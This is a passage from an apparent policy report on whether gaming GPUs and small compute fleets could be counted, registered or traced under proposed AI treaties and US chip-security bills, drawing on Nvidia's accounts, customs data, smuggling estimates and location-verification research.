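| January 2026 (year) | $16.0 billion | $22.2 billion | $22.5 billion |
| April 2026 (quarter) | Not published | $6.4 billion | $7.1 billion |
| July 2026 (quarter) | Not published | $7.2 billion | $7.9 billion |
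| October 2026 (quarter) | Not published | $8.2 billion | $9.8 billion |

(The middle column is total revenue minus Data Center revenue. Since April 2026 it is the same as Edge Computing.)

The Graphics segment leaves out cars and robots, but it is still an imperfect substitute because it includes some products that Nvidia counts under Data Center. In the latest quarter, Graphics revenue was $1.6 billion higher than Edge Computing revenue, so at least that much must have come from those products. The most likely explanation is that customers are installing workstation-class cards in servers.

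The two series also lead to different estimates of gaming revenue. In the year to January 2026, gaming was 72 percent of revenue outside data centers and 71 percent of the Graphics segment. Applying those shares to the October quarter gives $5.9 billion from the first series and $7.0 billion from the second. Both estimates could be too high, because gaming's share of revenue outside data centers had fallen for two years and because Nvidia attributed much of Edge Computing's growth in the April quarter to workstations. On the May call, Kress said consumer demand had fallen modestly as memory and PC prices rose.

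Revenue no longer moves with the number of cards. Graphics revenue rose 25 percent between the July and October quarters, while JPR's count of boards fell 9.9 percent between the second and third calendar quarters. The difference of about a month between the periods can't explain such a gap. Higher prices, more professional cards and the new RTX Spark chips could each explain part of it, but no one can separate their effects using the merged figures.

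A large purchase for AI training would not stand out in these accounts. At $5,000 each, the 20,500 RTX 5090s needed to reach the EU's training threshold in 90 days would cost little more than 1 percent of what Edge Computing earned in the October quarter, and Nvidia's revenue from them would be smaller still because it receives only part of the retail price.

### What the accounts and customs data show about countries

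Nvidia's breakdown of sales by country is a poor guide to where its products go, because it is based on where the direct customer has its headquarters. Nvidia adopted this method in the quarter ending in October 2025, and it warns in its filings that the final customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere.

| Customer's headquarters | Revenue, quarter ending July 2026 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
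| United States | $60.1 billion | 62% |
| Taiwan | $27.0 billion | 28% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $7.9 billion | 8% |
| Everywhere else | $1.3 billion | 1% |

The last row covers all of Europe, Japan, South Korea and India, where people own more than 1 percent of Nvidia's hardware. Taiwan's share is large because many board and server makers are headquartered there. Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe. It gives no such estimate for gaming cards in that filing.

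The figure for China is just as hard to interpret. It rose 73 percent between the April and July quarters, while Edge Computing revenue worldwide rose 13 percent. At $7.9 billion, it was nearly as large as the entire Graphics segment, so gaming cards can't account for most of it unless board makers elsewhere bought almost none. Much of it probably came from equipment for data centers, perhaps outside China.

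Customs data are more useful for locating the cards because they track the goods instead of the company. An import declaration normally gives the importer, the country of origin, the value and a description of the goods. Governments can read the full declaration, but the statistics they publish leave out the importer and give only totals for each product code.

Customs services worldwide share a system of six-digit product codes, in which graphics cards usually fall under computer parts (8473.30) or other computer units (8471.80). These codes also cover many products that can't train AI models. Some countries add more digits, but these rarely separate a gaming card from other circuit boards.

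Even if a shipment contains only graphics cards, its dollar value is hard to convert into computing power. At the 2026 prices used earlier, $1 million buys either 200 RTX 5090s, equal to about 42 H100s, or 1,590 RTX 5070s, equal to about 99 H100s. Import values are usually lower than shop prices, but the problem is the same.

China is the hardest case, because much of the world's board assembly takes place there. A card that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese gamer never crosses a border as a finished card. Subtracting exports from imports doesn't easily show how many cards stayed, because the imports are chips and the exports are boards, with different trade codes and very different values. Trading hubs like Hong Kong and Singapore are also difficult, because cards often pass through them on the way to another country.

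Records of individual shipments can sometimes show where cards went when sales records don't. The United States releases some details of cargo that arrives by sea, and data companies sell them. It doesn't release the same details for air cargo, and graphics cards are light and valuable enough to ship by air.

### How well did Nvidia know its buyers?

The cryptocurrency boom of 2017 is the best test of how much a maker knows about where its cards are. People mined the currency Ether, meaning they earned it by running calculations on graphics cards. Ether's price rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later, and miners bought gaming cards in large numbers.

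Nvidia's gaming revenue grew 52 percent year over year in the second quarter of its fiscal year 2018 and 25 percent in the third. Together, the two quarters ran from about May to October 2017. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, later examined what Nvidia knew about the reasons for the growth and published its findings in *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022).

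The SEC found that some of Nvidia's sales staff, particularly in China, had reported large increases in demand from miners. The company "could not track when and which specific Gaming GPUs were purchased" for mining. Its staff instead estimated the effect from various assumptions, and their estimates indicated that mining was a significant factor in the growth of gaming revenue. Nvidia didn't mention this in its reports for those two quarters, although analysts and investors kept asking about it. It first disclosed mining's role in gaming revenue in its February 2018 annual report.

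Nvidia had much better information about the processors it had launched for large mining operations, partly to keep gaming cards available for gamers. Because only miners had a reason to buy these processors, Nvidia could attribute their sales to mining, and it reported mining as a significant part of their revenue category. The SEC objected that this made Nvidia's silence about mining in its gaming card sales more misleading, since a reader could infer that mining mattered only in the category where Nvidia had reported it.

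Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty in May 2022 to settle, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The violations required only negligence, not intent. The order is good evidence of what the SEC concluded from its investigation, but no court tested those conclusions. It also doesn't give Nvidia's estimate of mining's share, the number of cards or the name of any buyer.

The case suggests that a manufacturer can notice a large shift in demand but still be unable to identify the cards or the people behind it. Mining should have been relatively easy to notice, because it affected the whole market, rose with a public price and had buyers whom salespeople recognized. A buyer collecting 20,500 cards for one training run would stand out far less. But the findings describe 2017, and Nvidia may keep better records now that export controls give it a reason to.

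An investor lawsuit covering the same period may provide more evidence. The plaintiffs say Nvidia misled them about mining and channel inventory, the unsold stock held by distributors and shops. A judge dismissed the case in 2021, but an appeals court revived part of it in 2023. In March 2026 the district court allowed it to proceed on behalf of everyone who bought Nvidia shares between August 10, 2017 and November 15, 2018, apart from company insiders. A trial could make Nvidia's internal estimates public.

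### How Epoch AI counts data-center chips

For data-center chips, researchers can get much further with public accounts. Epoch AI estimates how many of each chip Nvidia has sold with a simple division:

chips sold = revenue from AI computing × that chip's share of the revenue ÷ its average price.

Nvidia's fiscal year 2024, which ended in January 2024, shows how this works. Nvidia earned $38.9 billion from data-center computing products. Epoch AI attributes about 80 percent of such revenue in that period to the H100 and puts the chip's average price in 2023 at about $30,700, so

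$38.9 billion × 0.8 ÷ $30,700 ≈ 1.0 million H100s.

(Epoch AI's full model works quarter by quarter, uses a range of prices and subtracts a small amount for software and cloud services.)

In late 2025, Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million for the same period. Those errors of 8 and 15 percent are small for an estimate based on press reports of prices.

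Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out, and its method would work badly for them. It assumes prices between $22,000 and about $49,000 for Hopper and Blackwell chips, apart from the weaker versions for China. Gaming cards range from a few hundred dollars to several thousand, and Nvidia doesn't publish what board makers pay for the chips. The last annual gaming revenue figure, $16.0 billion, would mean 80 million chips at an average of $200 each, or 40 million at $400. JPR's shipment count for 2025 plus the earlier rough estimate of laptop chips comes to about 62 million from all makers, so the revenue figure neither confirms nor contradicts JPR's count.

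There is also no check like the one Huang provided. Epoch AI doesn't count every professional card either. It rounds sales of the L40, a cheaper data-center GPU, down to zero because there is so little information about them.

### Why the smuggling estimate has such a wide range

A good count of chips sold doesn't show where they ended up. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled to China through 2025 (90 percent confidence interval). The range is this wide even though these chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, need an export license for China and have been the subject of criminal cases.

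None of the estimate comes from a register of chips. Epoch AI started with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, left legal supply chains. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that total. It then adjusted for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and for cases that nobody had discovered:

total = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of cases detected.

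The detection rate causes most of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's best guess is about 25 percent, based partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. The report gives a range of 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. With the other terms fixed, a 10 percent rate implies eight times as many chips as an 80 percent rate and six times as many as a 60 percent rate.

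A second calculation uses the number of sellers journalists found in China and how many chips each one handled. It gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first. Averaging the two produced the published median of 660,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both calculations rely heavily on press reports, and some of the same chips probably appear in both.

Even an inspection doesn't always show where the cards went. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, one Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inventory of the company's equipment found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has established where the other roughly 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

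Gaming cards would be much harder to trace this way, because no one sends inspectors to count them in buyers' homes and because there are so many of them. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, 11.2 million boards shipped, compared with the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Huang counted over about three years. An estimate of how many gaming cards were in one country, or owned by one kind of buyer, would probably have a wider range than Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips. The total stock is not unusually uncertain, since the low and high estimates in this reference differ by a factor of 3.7.

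### Traces a card leaves after the sale

Once someone starts using a card, software can reveal its location more accurately than sales records do. Graphics drivers, the apps that update them, Windows and game platforms can all send their makers data about the PC, called telemetry, which can include the card's model. Each connection also shows an internet address, which usually gives the country and often the city.

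Steam's hardware survey shows how much detail such programs can collect. An ordinary game account reveals more about the owner, because it may include an email address, payment details and connection history. Some anti-cheat programs also record identifiers from a PC's hardware so that a banned player can't return with a new account.

Nvidia's chips have a permanent identifier that the company's software tools can read. It doesn't match the serial number on the card's label, so an investigator who found the identifier in a log would need the board maker to connect it to a sale. It is unclear whether board makers keep a list pairing the two numbers.

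Telemetry is least useful for finding training clusters, the machines that matter most here. A gamer's PC connects to game servers every day, but a training cluster typically runs Linux, never runs Steam and may sit behind a firewall that blocks outgoing data. Its owner can also install drivers without the app that reports to Nvidia.

Nvidia might be able to compare the number of RTX 5090s that shops have sold with the number that have ever contacted its servers. An unusually large difference would suggest that many cards are in clusters, in warehouses or offline. Outsiders can't make this comparison, because Valve publishes percentages instead of counts and nobody publishes sales of the RTX 5090.

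Privacy law limits what governments and companies can do with this information. In the EU, a program generally needs the user's consent to read data from their computer, unless it needs the data to provide a service the user requested. A company that collects data for one purpose can't freely reuse it for another, and must justify how long it keeps the data. US law is looser, but investigators still need a subpoena, court order or warrant to demand account records, depending on which records they want. Neither the EU nor the US has a general law requiring Nvidia or Valve to keep a list of who uses which card.

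Warranty records connect a serial number to a person more directly. Board makers commonly offer about three years of cover, and some add time for buyers who register. Registration is usually optional, and buyers who don't register appear in the records only if their card fails and they make a claim. If 3 percent of buyers made a claim, for example, a quarter's shipment of 11.2 million boards would eventually produce about 336,000 names and addresses.

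Those names would also be a biased sample, because some warranties exclude commercial use, which gives the owner of a training cluster a reason not to file a claim. Board makers keep the records in many separate databases. Nvidia reported adding $391 million to its product warranty liabilities in the July 2026 quarter, but most of that related to the segment that contains data-center products.

### From a country down to a household

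Trade data can give a rough total for a country that imports nearly all its cards and re-exports few. If such a country imported $100 million worth of graphics cards in a year, at an average value of $300 to $600 each, it received between 170,000 and 330,000 cards. The error grows quickly if the product code includes other goods or if traders re-export the cards. A government could improve the estimate by reading its own customs declarations, which name the importer and may list the models.

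Buyers who place large orders are the easiest to identify. A distributor that sells 20,500 RTX 5090s to one company has an invoice, a delivery address and a record of the bank transfer, and investigators could obtain all three. Public tenders can reveal a bulk buyer without any legal demand, as C4ADS showed for Chinese institutions. But a patient buyer can split the purchase among different shops, each of which would see only some of the orders and have no reason to combine its records with the others'. At 50 cards per order, buying 20,500 cards would take 410 orders, and buying the 2,050 cards that could perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days would take only 41.

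A small company normally records its equipment purchases in its accounts so that it can deduct the cost from its taxes. The 75 RTX 5090s that would bring a studio to the draft treaty's cluster threshold cost about $375,000 at $5,000 each, too much to record as office supplies. A tax inspector or a court could therefore establish what such a company had bought, but they would first need a reason to look, and the accounts might list "workstations" without naming the cards inside them.

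Records of household purchases are useful mainly for checking a known suspect. If the order is recent enough, an online shop can confirm that the suspect ordered an RTX 5070 and where it was delivered, but not that the card is still there. If someone bought a card second-hand for cash, there may be no record connecting it to them until they log in to a game or send it in for repair.

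## Could small holdings be registered or traced?

Governments could probably register most small fleets, but not most gaming cards. A company or laboratory with a few dozen servers has accounts, staff and a fixed address. The strictest published proposal would cover such fleets but deliberately exempts single gaming PCs. The technical methods for tracking a chip after its sale need features that most cards already in use don't have.

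### How many gaming cards make a covered cluster

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines AI chips broadly, including GPUs, NPUs and possibly hardware that wasn't designed for AI but works well for it. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so they rely on total capacity. Any chips that could train or run AI models count toward the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

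The number of gaming cards the threshold allows depends on how one measures their speed. The draft uses TPP, the score from the US export rules, which rates gaming cards at twice the stricter 16-bit speed used for the estimates above. An H100 scores 15,824, and the threshold is 16 times that, or 253,184.

The draft also has a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s. A group of chips is covered if it exceeds either limit.

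| Card | Cards to exceed the limit by TPP | By the stricter 16-bit speed | By memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 38 | 76 | 41 |
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 48 | 96 | 54 |
| RTX 5080 (16 GB) | 71 | 141 | 81 |
| RTX 5070 (12 GB) | 129 | 257 | 107 |
| RTX 4060 (8 GB) | 262 | 524 | 161 |
| RTX 3060 (12 GB) | 311 | 621 | 107 |

Collections of slower cards would reach the memory limit before the TPP limit. An internet café with 161 RTX 4060s would exceed the memory limit even though its total TPP would be less than that of ten H100s. Scher and colleagues want a threshold that nobody crosses by accident. This one works for households but may not work for businesses with many ordinary PCs.

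### What the owner would have to do

A covered cluster would have to be in a facility that the government has declared to the treaty's technical body and that inspectors can visit. The national register would list the cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving any of the chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

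Owners would keep their chips, but those with clusters under 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move them into a larger monitored site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. Their view seems fair for a university cluster but makes little sense for the café, whose customers need the cards in the PCs in front of them.

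The rules would apply to existing chips as well as new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so even a small share of the world's total could matter. In their timetable, authorities locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. Locating the rest takes up to two years, though the entry for a single H100 is "Never". The treaty text allows only 120 days to register everything above 16 H100-equivalents, which seems less realistic than the longer timetable.

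Hardware below the threshold could stay where it is, as long as nobody combines it with other chips, rotates it among sites or uses it for banned training. Owners couldn't split up a larger cluster to escape the rules. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. If that limit applies to the total in an order, it would cover an order of three RTX 5090s or nine RTX 5070s, but not an order of one gaming card.

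Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of every chip that powerful but decided against it, partly because they expect few to remain untracked once authorities have cataloged the clusters. That may be true of H100s, but not of gaming cards, which provide an estimated 10.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power across some 260 million machines.

A register of gaming cards would also have to be almost complete to be useful. If owners registered 99 percent of the 200 million desktop cards, the missing 2 million would together match the rated speed of about 88,000 H100s. That is more than 30 times the 2,600 H100s that could reach the EU's training threshold in 90 days. The missing cards would still be scattered and hard to combine, but anyone who had gathered cards for a secret training run would be among the least likely to register them.

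### Why a memory limit would skip gaming cards

Rahman finds that hardware spread over sites that are each below the treaty's speed threshold could support training runs that exceed every training threshold now in law or proposed, though at a steeply rising cost. He therefore recommends that the treaty also limit high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory next to the processor in most data-center GPUs. His proposed limit is also 1,280 GB. He estimates that it would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10^25 FLOP by about half. It would also force the developer to use more sites and people, which would give investigators more to find.

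This limit would intentionally leave out gaming cards because they use a cheaper kind of memory called GDDR. Rahman excludes them to keep the burden on ordinary users low. No amount of GDDR would require research workstations, gaming PCs or rendering farms to be registered.

Rahman describes the treaty draft as counting only computing speed, but the version quoted above already limits "accelerator memory" without naming a type. The café would have to register under that broader wording but not under Rahman's. His version is better for such owners, but it also exempts professional workstation cards with GDDR from the memory limit, though not from the speed limit. Some of those cards have several times as much memory as a gaming card.

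The burden on small laboratories may be higher than Rahman suggests. He lists eight-GPU servers with 640 GB among the machines that stay well below the limit. That is true of a server with eight H100s, but one with eight B200s has 1,440 GB and would exceed both the memory and speed limits on its own.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is a way to confirm that a chip is where its owner claims. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, compare several methods and consider those based on signal delay the most promising. The check has four steps:

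1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message.
2. The chip answers and proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it.
3. The server measures how long the answer took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

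10 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

of fiber away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. GPS would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that its signals are easy to fake and often can't penetrate data-center walls.

The method has worked in a demonstration with H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Its main weakness is the key stored on the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, and another device could then answer in the chip's place. They propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences instead, which identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

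Even if it worked perfectly, a location check based on signal delay would not show who has the cards or how many are in one room, which a regulator would need to know to find an unregistered cluster. Export officials want to know whether a chip has left Malaysia for China, and locating it to within several hundred kilometers is often enough for that. But signal delay can't distinguish a bedroom from a warehouse in the same city. A regulator might notice 40 cards responding from one internet address, but only if gaming cards were required to respond to the checks.

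### Licenses that expire

A stricter method would make chips stop working unless an authority kept renewing their permission. Rahman describes a version called offline licensing, which Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed in 2024. Each chip would store a time-limited license. The authority wouldn't need to find unregistered chips, because they would stop working when their licenses ran out.

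This would be a drastic measure for gaming cards. A failure at the licensing authority could disable millions of PCs, and people who play offline would have to connect regularly to keep their cards working. Whoever controlled the licenses would also have power over a large share of the world's home computers.

### How long replacement would take

Neither method can be added to most of the cards already sold. Rahman notes that current chips lack these mechanisms and that a later update can add them only where suitable firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) already exists. Scher and colleagues add that owners could refuse the update, and suggest bundling it with important security fixes. With gaming cards, a bundled update would mostly reach players, who install new drivers for new games, because a training cluster can run on an old driver for years.

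The alternative is to build the feature into new cards and wait for the old ones to wear out. The AI Impacts lifespan curve, with a mean of six years, gives a rough idea of the wait. If sales are steady and every new card has the feature, half of the cards in use would still lack it after three years, about a tenth after six and almost none after nine. That tenth would be the oldest and slowest cards, but with today's desktop stock it would still be 20 million of them.

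Manufacturers would have to develop the feature first. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for a version that could withstand a capable state acting covertly, with weaker versions possible in months. If work on the stronger version began at the end of 2026, the share of cards without it would fall to a tenth sometime between 2034 and 2037. The estimate is for AI chips, and a secure design for gaming cards that cost a few hundred dollars might take longer.

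### Would the US chip-security bills cover gaming cards?

The most relevant bill in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop exported AI chips from being diverted to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). It was still pending on December 3, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate who put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent.

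Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, quotes the committee's text of the bill at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for any "covered integrated circuit product" that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Location checks by signal would qualify, as would periodic inspections of the buyer's site. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

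It is unclear from the quoted passages whether a gaming card is a covered product. If the term follows the existing export limit for consumer GPUs, a TPP of 4,800, it would include the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 but none of the thirty models in Valve's July list. Either way, the requirement applies to chips abroad, so a studio in Ohio that bought 100 RTX 5090s from an American shop would have no new duties.

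The bill is also unlikely to lead to expiring licenses. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, the text cannot be read to require a kill switch or a block on use outside an approved area. The page seems to predate the committee's version of the bill.

The industry disagrees over whether tracking is practical even for data-center chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia didn't confirm this. At the end of November, it announced that some foreign cloud providers would have to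 use its tracking technology, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported. The announcement concerned advanced AI chips at cloud companies and didn't cover graphics cards sold in shops.

### Why staff are easier to reach than volunteers

Most ways to verify what chips are doing depend on having a building to visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification, some on the chip, some around it and some that depend on people. The equipment around the chips includes network taps and sensors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data center and the outside world. A small company could install such equipment in its server room at some expense, but nobody is going to install it in 100,000 homes.

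Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic instead, but Rahman rates this as very ineffective because nearly all traffic is encrypted. He thinks limiting home connection speeds would work well against anyone but a state, though he rejects the idea because it would slow down everyone's internet.

Methods that rely on people could start immediately because they need no new hardware. Rahman argues that a run spread over many sites needs far more staff than a run in one data center, because somebody has to buy, install and repair the machines at each site. Any of those employees could report the run. He proposes a reward program for reporting unauthorized training runs, modeled on the SEC's whistleblower program, which pays 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman says the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting export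 violations.

Rewards for informants would do less against volunteer projects. An employee may know where the other sites are and what the company is training, but a volunteer sees one program on one PC and may have no idea that the run is illegal. The reward also depends on a large penalty, which a hobby project may be unable to pay. Volunteers who believe in the project have little reason to report it. The useful informants are the few organizers who run the central server and can see the whole pool.

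Inspections have the same problem. Rahman points out that a single site can yield evidence about the rest of a network, which is plausible if the site belongs to a company with purchase records and a payroll. A search of a volunteer's home would normally require a warrant and would find a gaming PC and perhaps the address of the project's server. The run could continue without that PC. Rahman cites nuclear inspections as a precedent, but those took place 18 times a year, and the middle recruitment case has 118,000 volunteers.

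Inspectors also need to arrive at short notice. Rehman criticizes the Chip Security Act for requiring only "periodic" checks, since an owner who knows the date can move the hardware beforehand. This is a bigger problem for small fleets than for data centers, because 38 gaming cards fit in a van.

### Does the gap matter?

One side argues that leftover consumer hardware is too weak and impractical to need control. Scher and colleagues consider training on 16 or fewer H100s a minimal risk, provided that governments also restrict AI research. Gaming cards could supply far more computing power in total, but they are hard to combine because they have little memory, slow connections and unreliable availability. No public training run using them has come close to the EU threshold.

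The opposing argument is that better algorithms make any fixed stock of chips more capable each year. After three years of the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s could train a model equal to today's 10^24 FLOP model in 27 days instead of two years. The hardware in the middle recruitment case can perform 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which would then be equivalent to about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP at today's efficiency.

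Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar discovery could make existing hardware much more dangerous before regulators had time to lower their thresholds.

How quickly this happens depends heavily on policy. Rahman assumes that under the treaty, algorithms would still improve by 50 percent a year. At that rate, the middle recruitment case would be worth only 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP after three years, about an eighth of what it would be at the faster rate.

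The two sides also disagree about what makes a model dangerous. If the main concern is who has the most capable model, gaming cards can be ignored, because data centers benefit from the same algorithms and would stay ahead. But some abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, may be dangerous in anyone's hands. In that case, it matters when a scattered pool of cards can reach that level, even if the frontier is far ahead by then. The second view seems right for the worst risks, but it doesn't follow that governments should register gaming cards now.

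Registering and tracing cards would place a considerable burden on owners. If registering a card took ten minutes, 200 million cards would take 33 million hours, and every resale would need another entry. A leaked register would show burglars which homes had a $5,000 graphics card, and regular location checks could reveal when people were at home. The register would still leave out the people regulators were most worried about.

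Registration is easier to justify for small fleets than for consumer GPUs. Small fleets have far fewer owners, most of whom already keep the necessary records, and some paperwork is reasonable for a cluster worth several hundred thousand dollars. Requiring owners to move their hardware is harder to justify than requiring them to declare it, at least for studios and laboratories that need their machines on site.

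If algorithms improved until a few hundred gaming PCs could train a dangerous model, even a very good hardware register would fail. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research, which would affect far fewer people than a register would, since they think only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to do that research. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.
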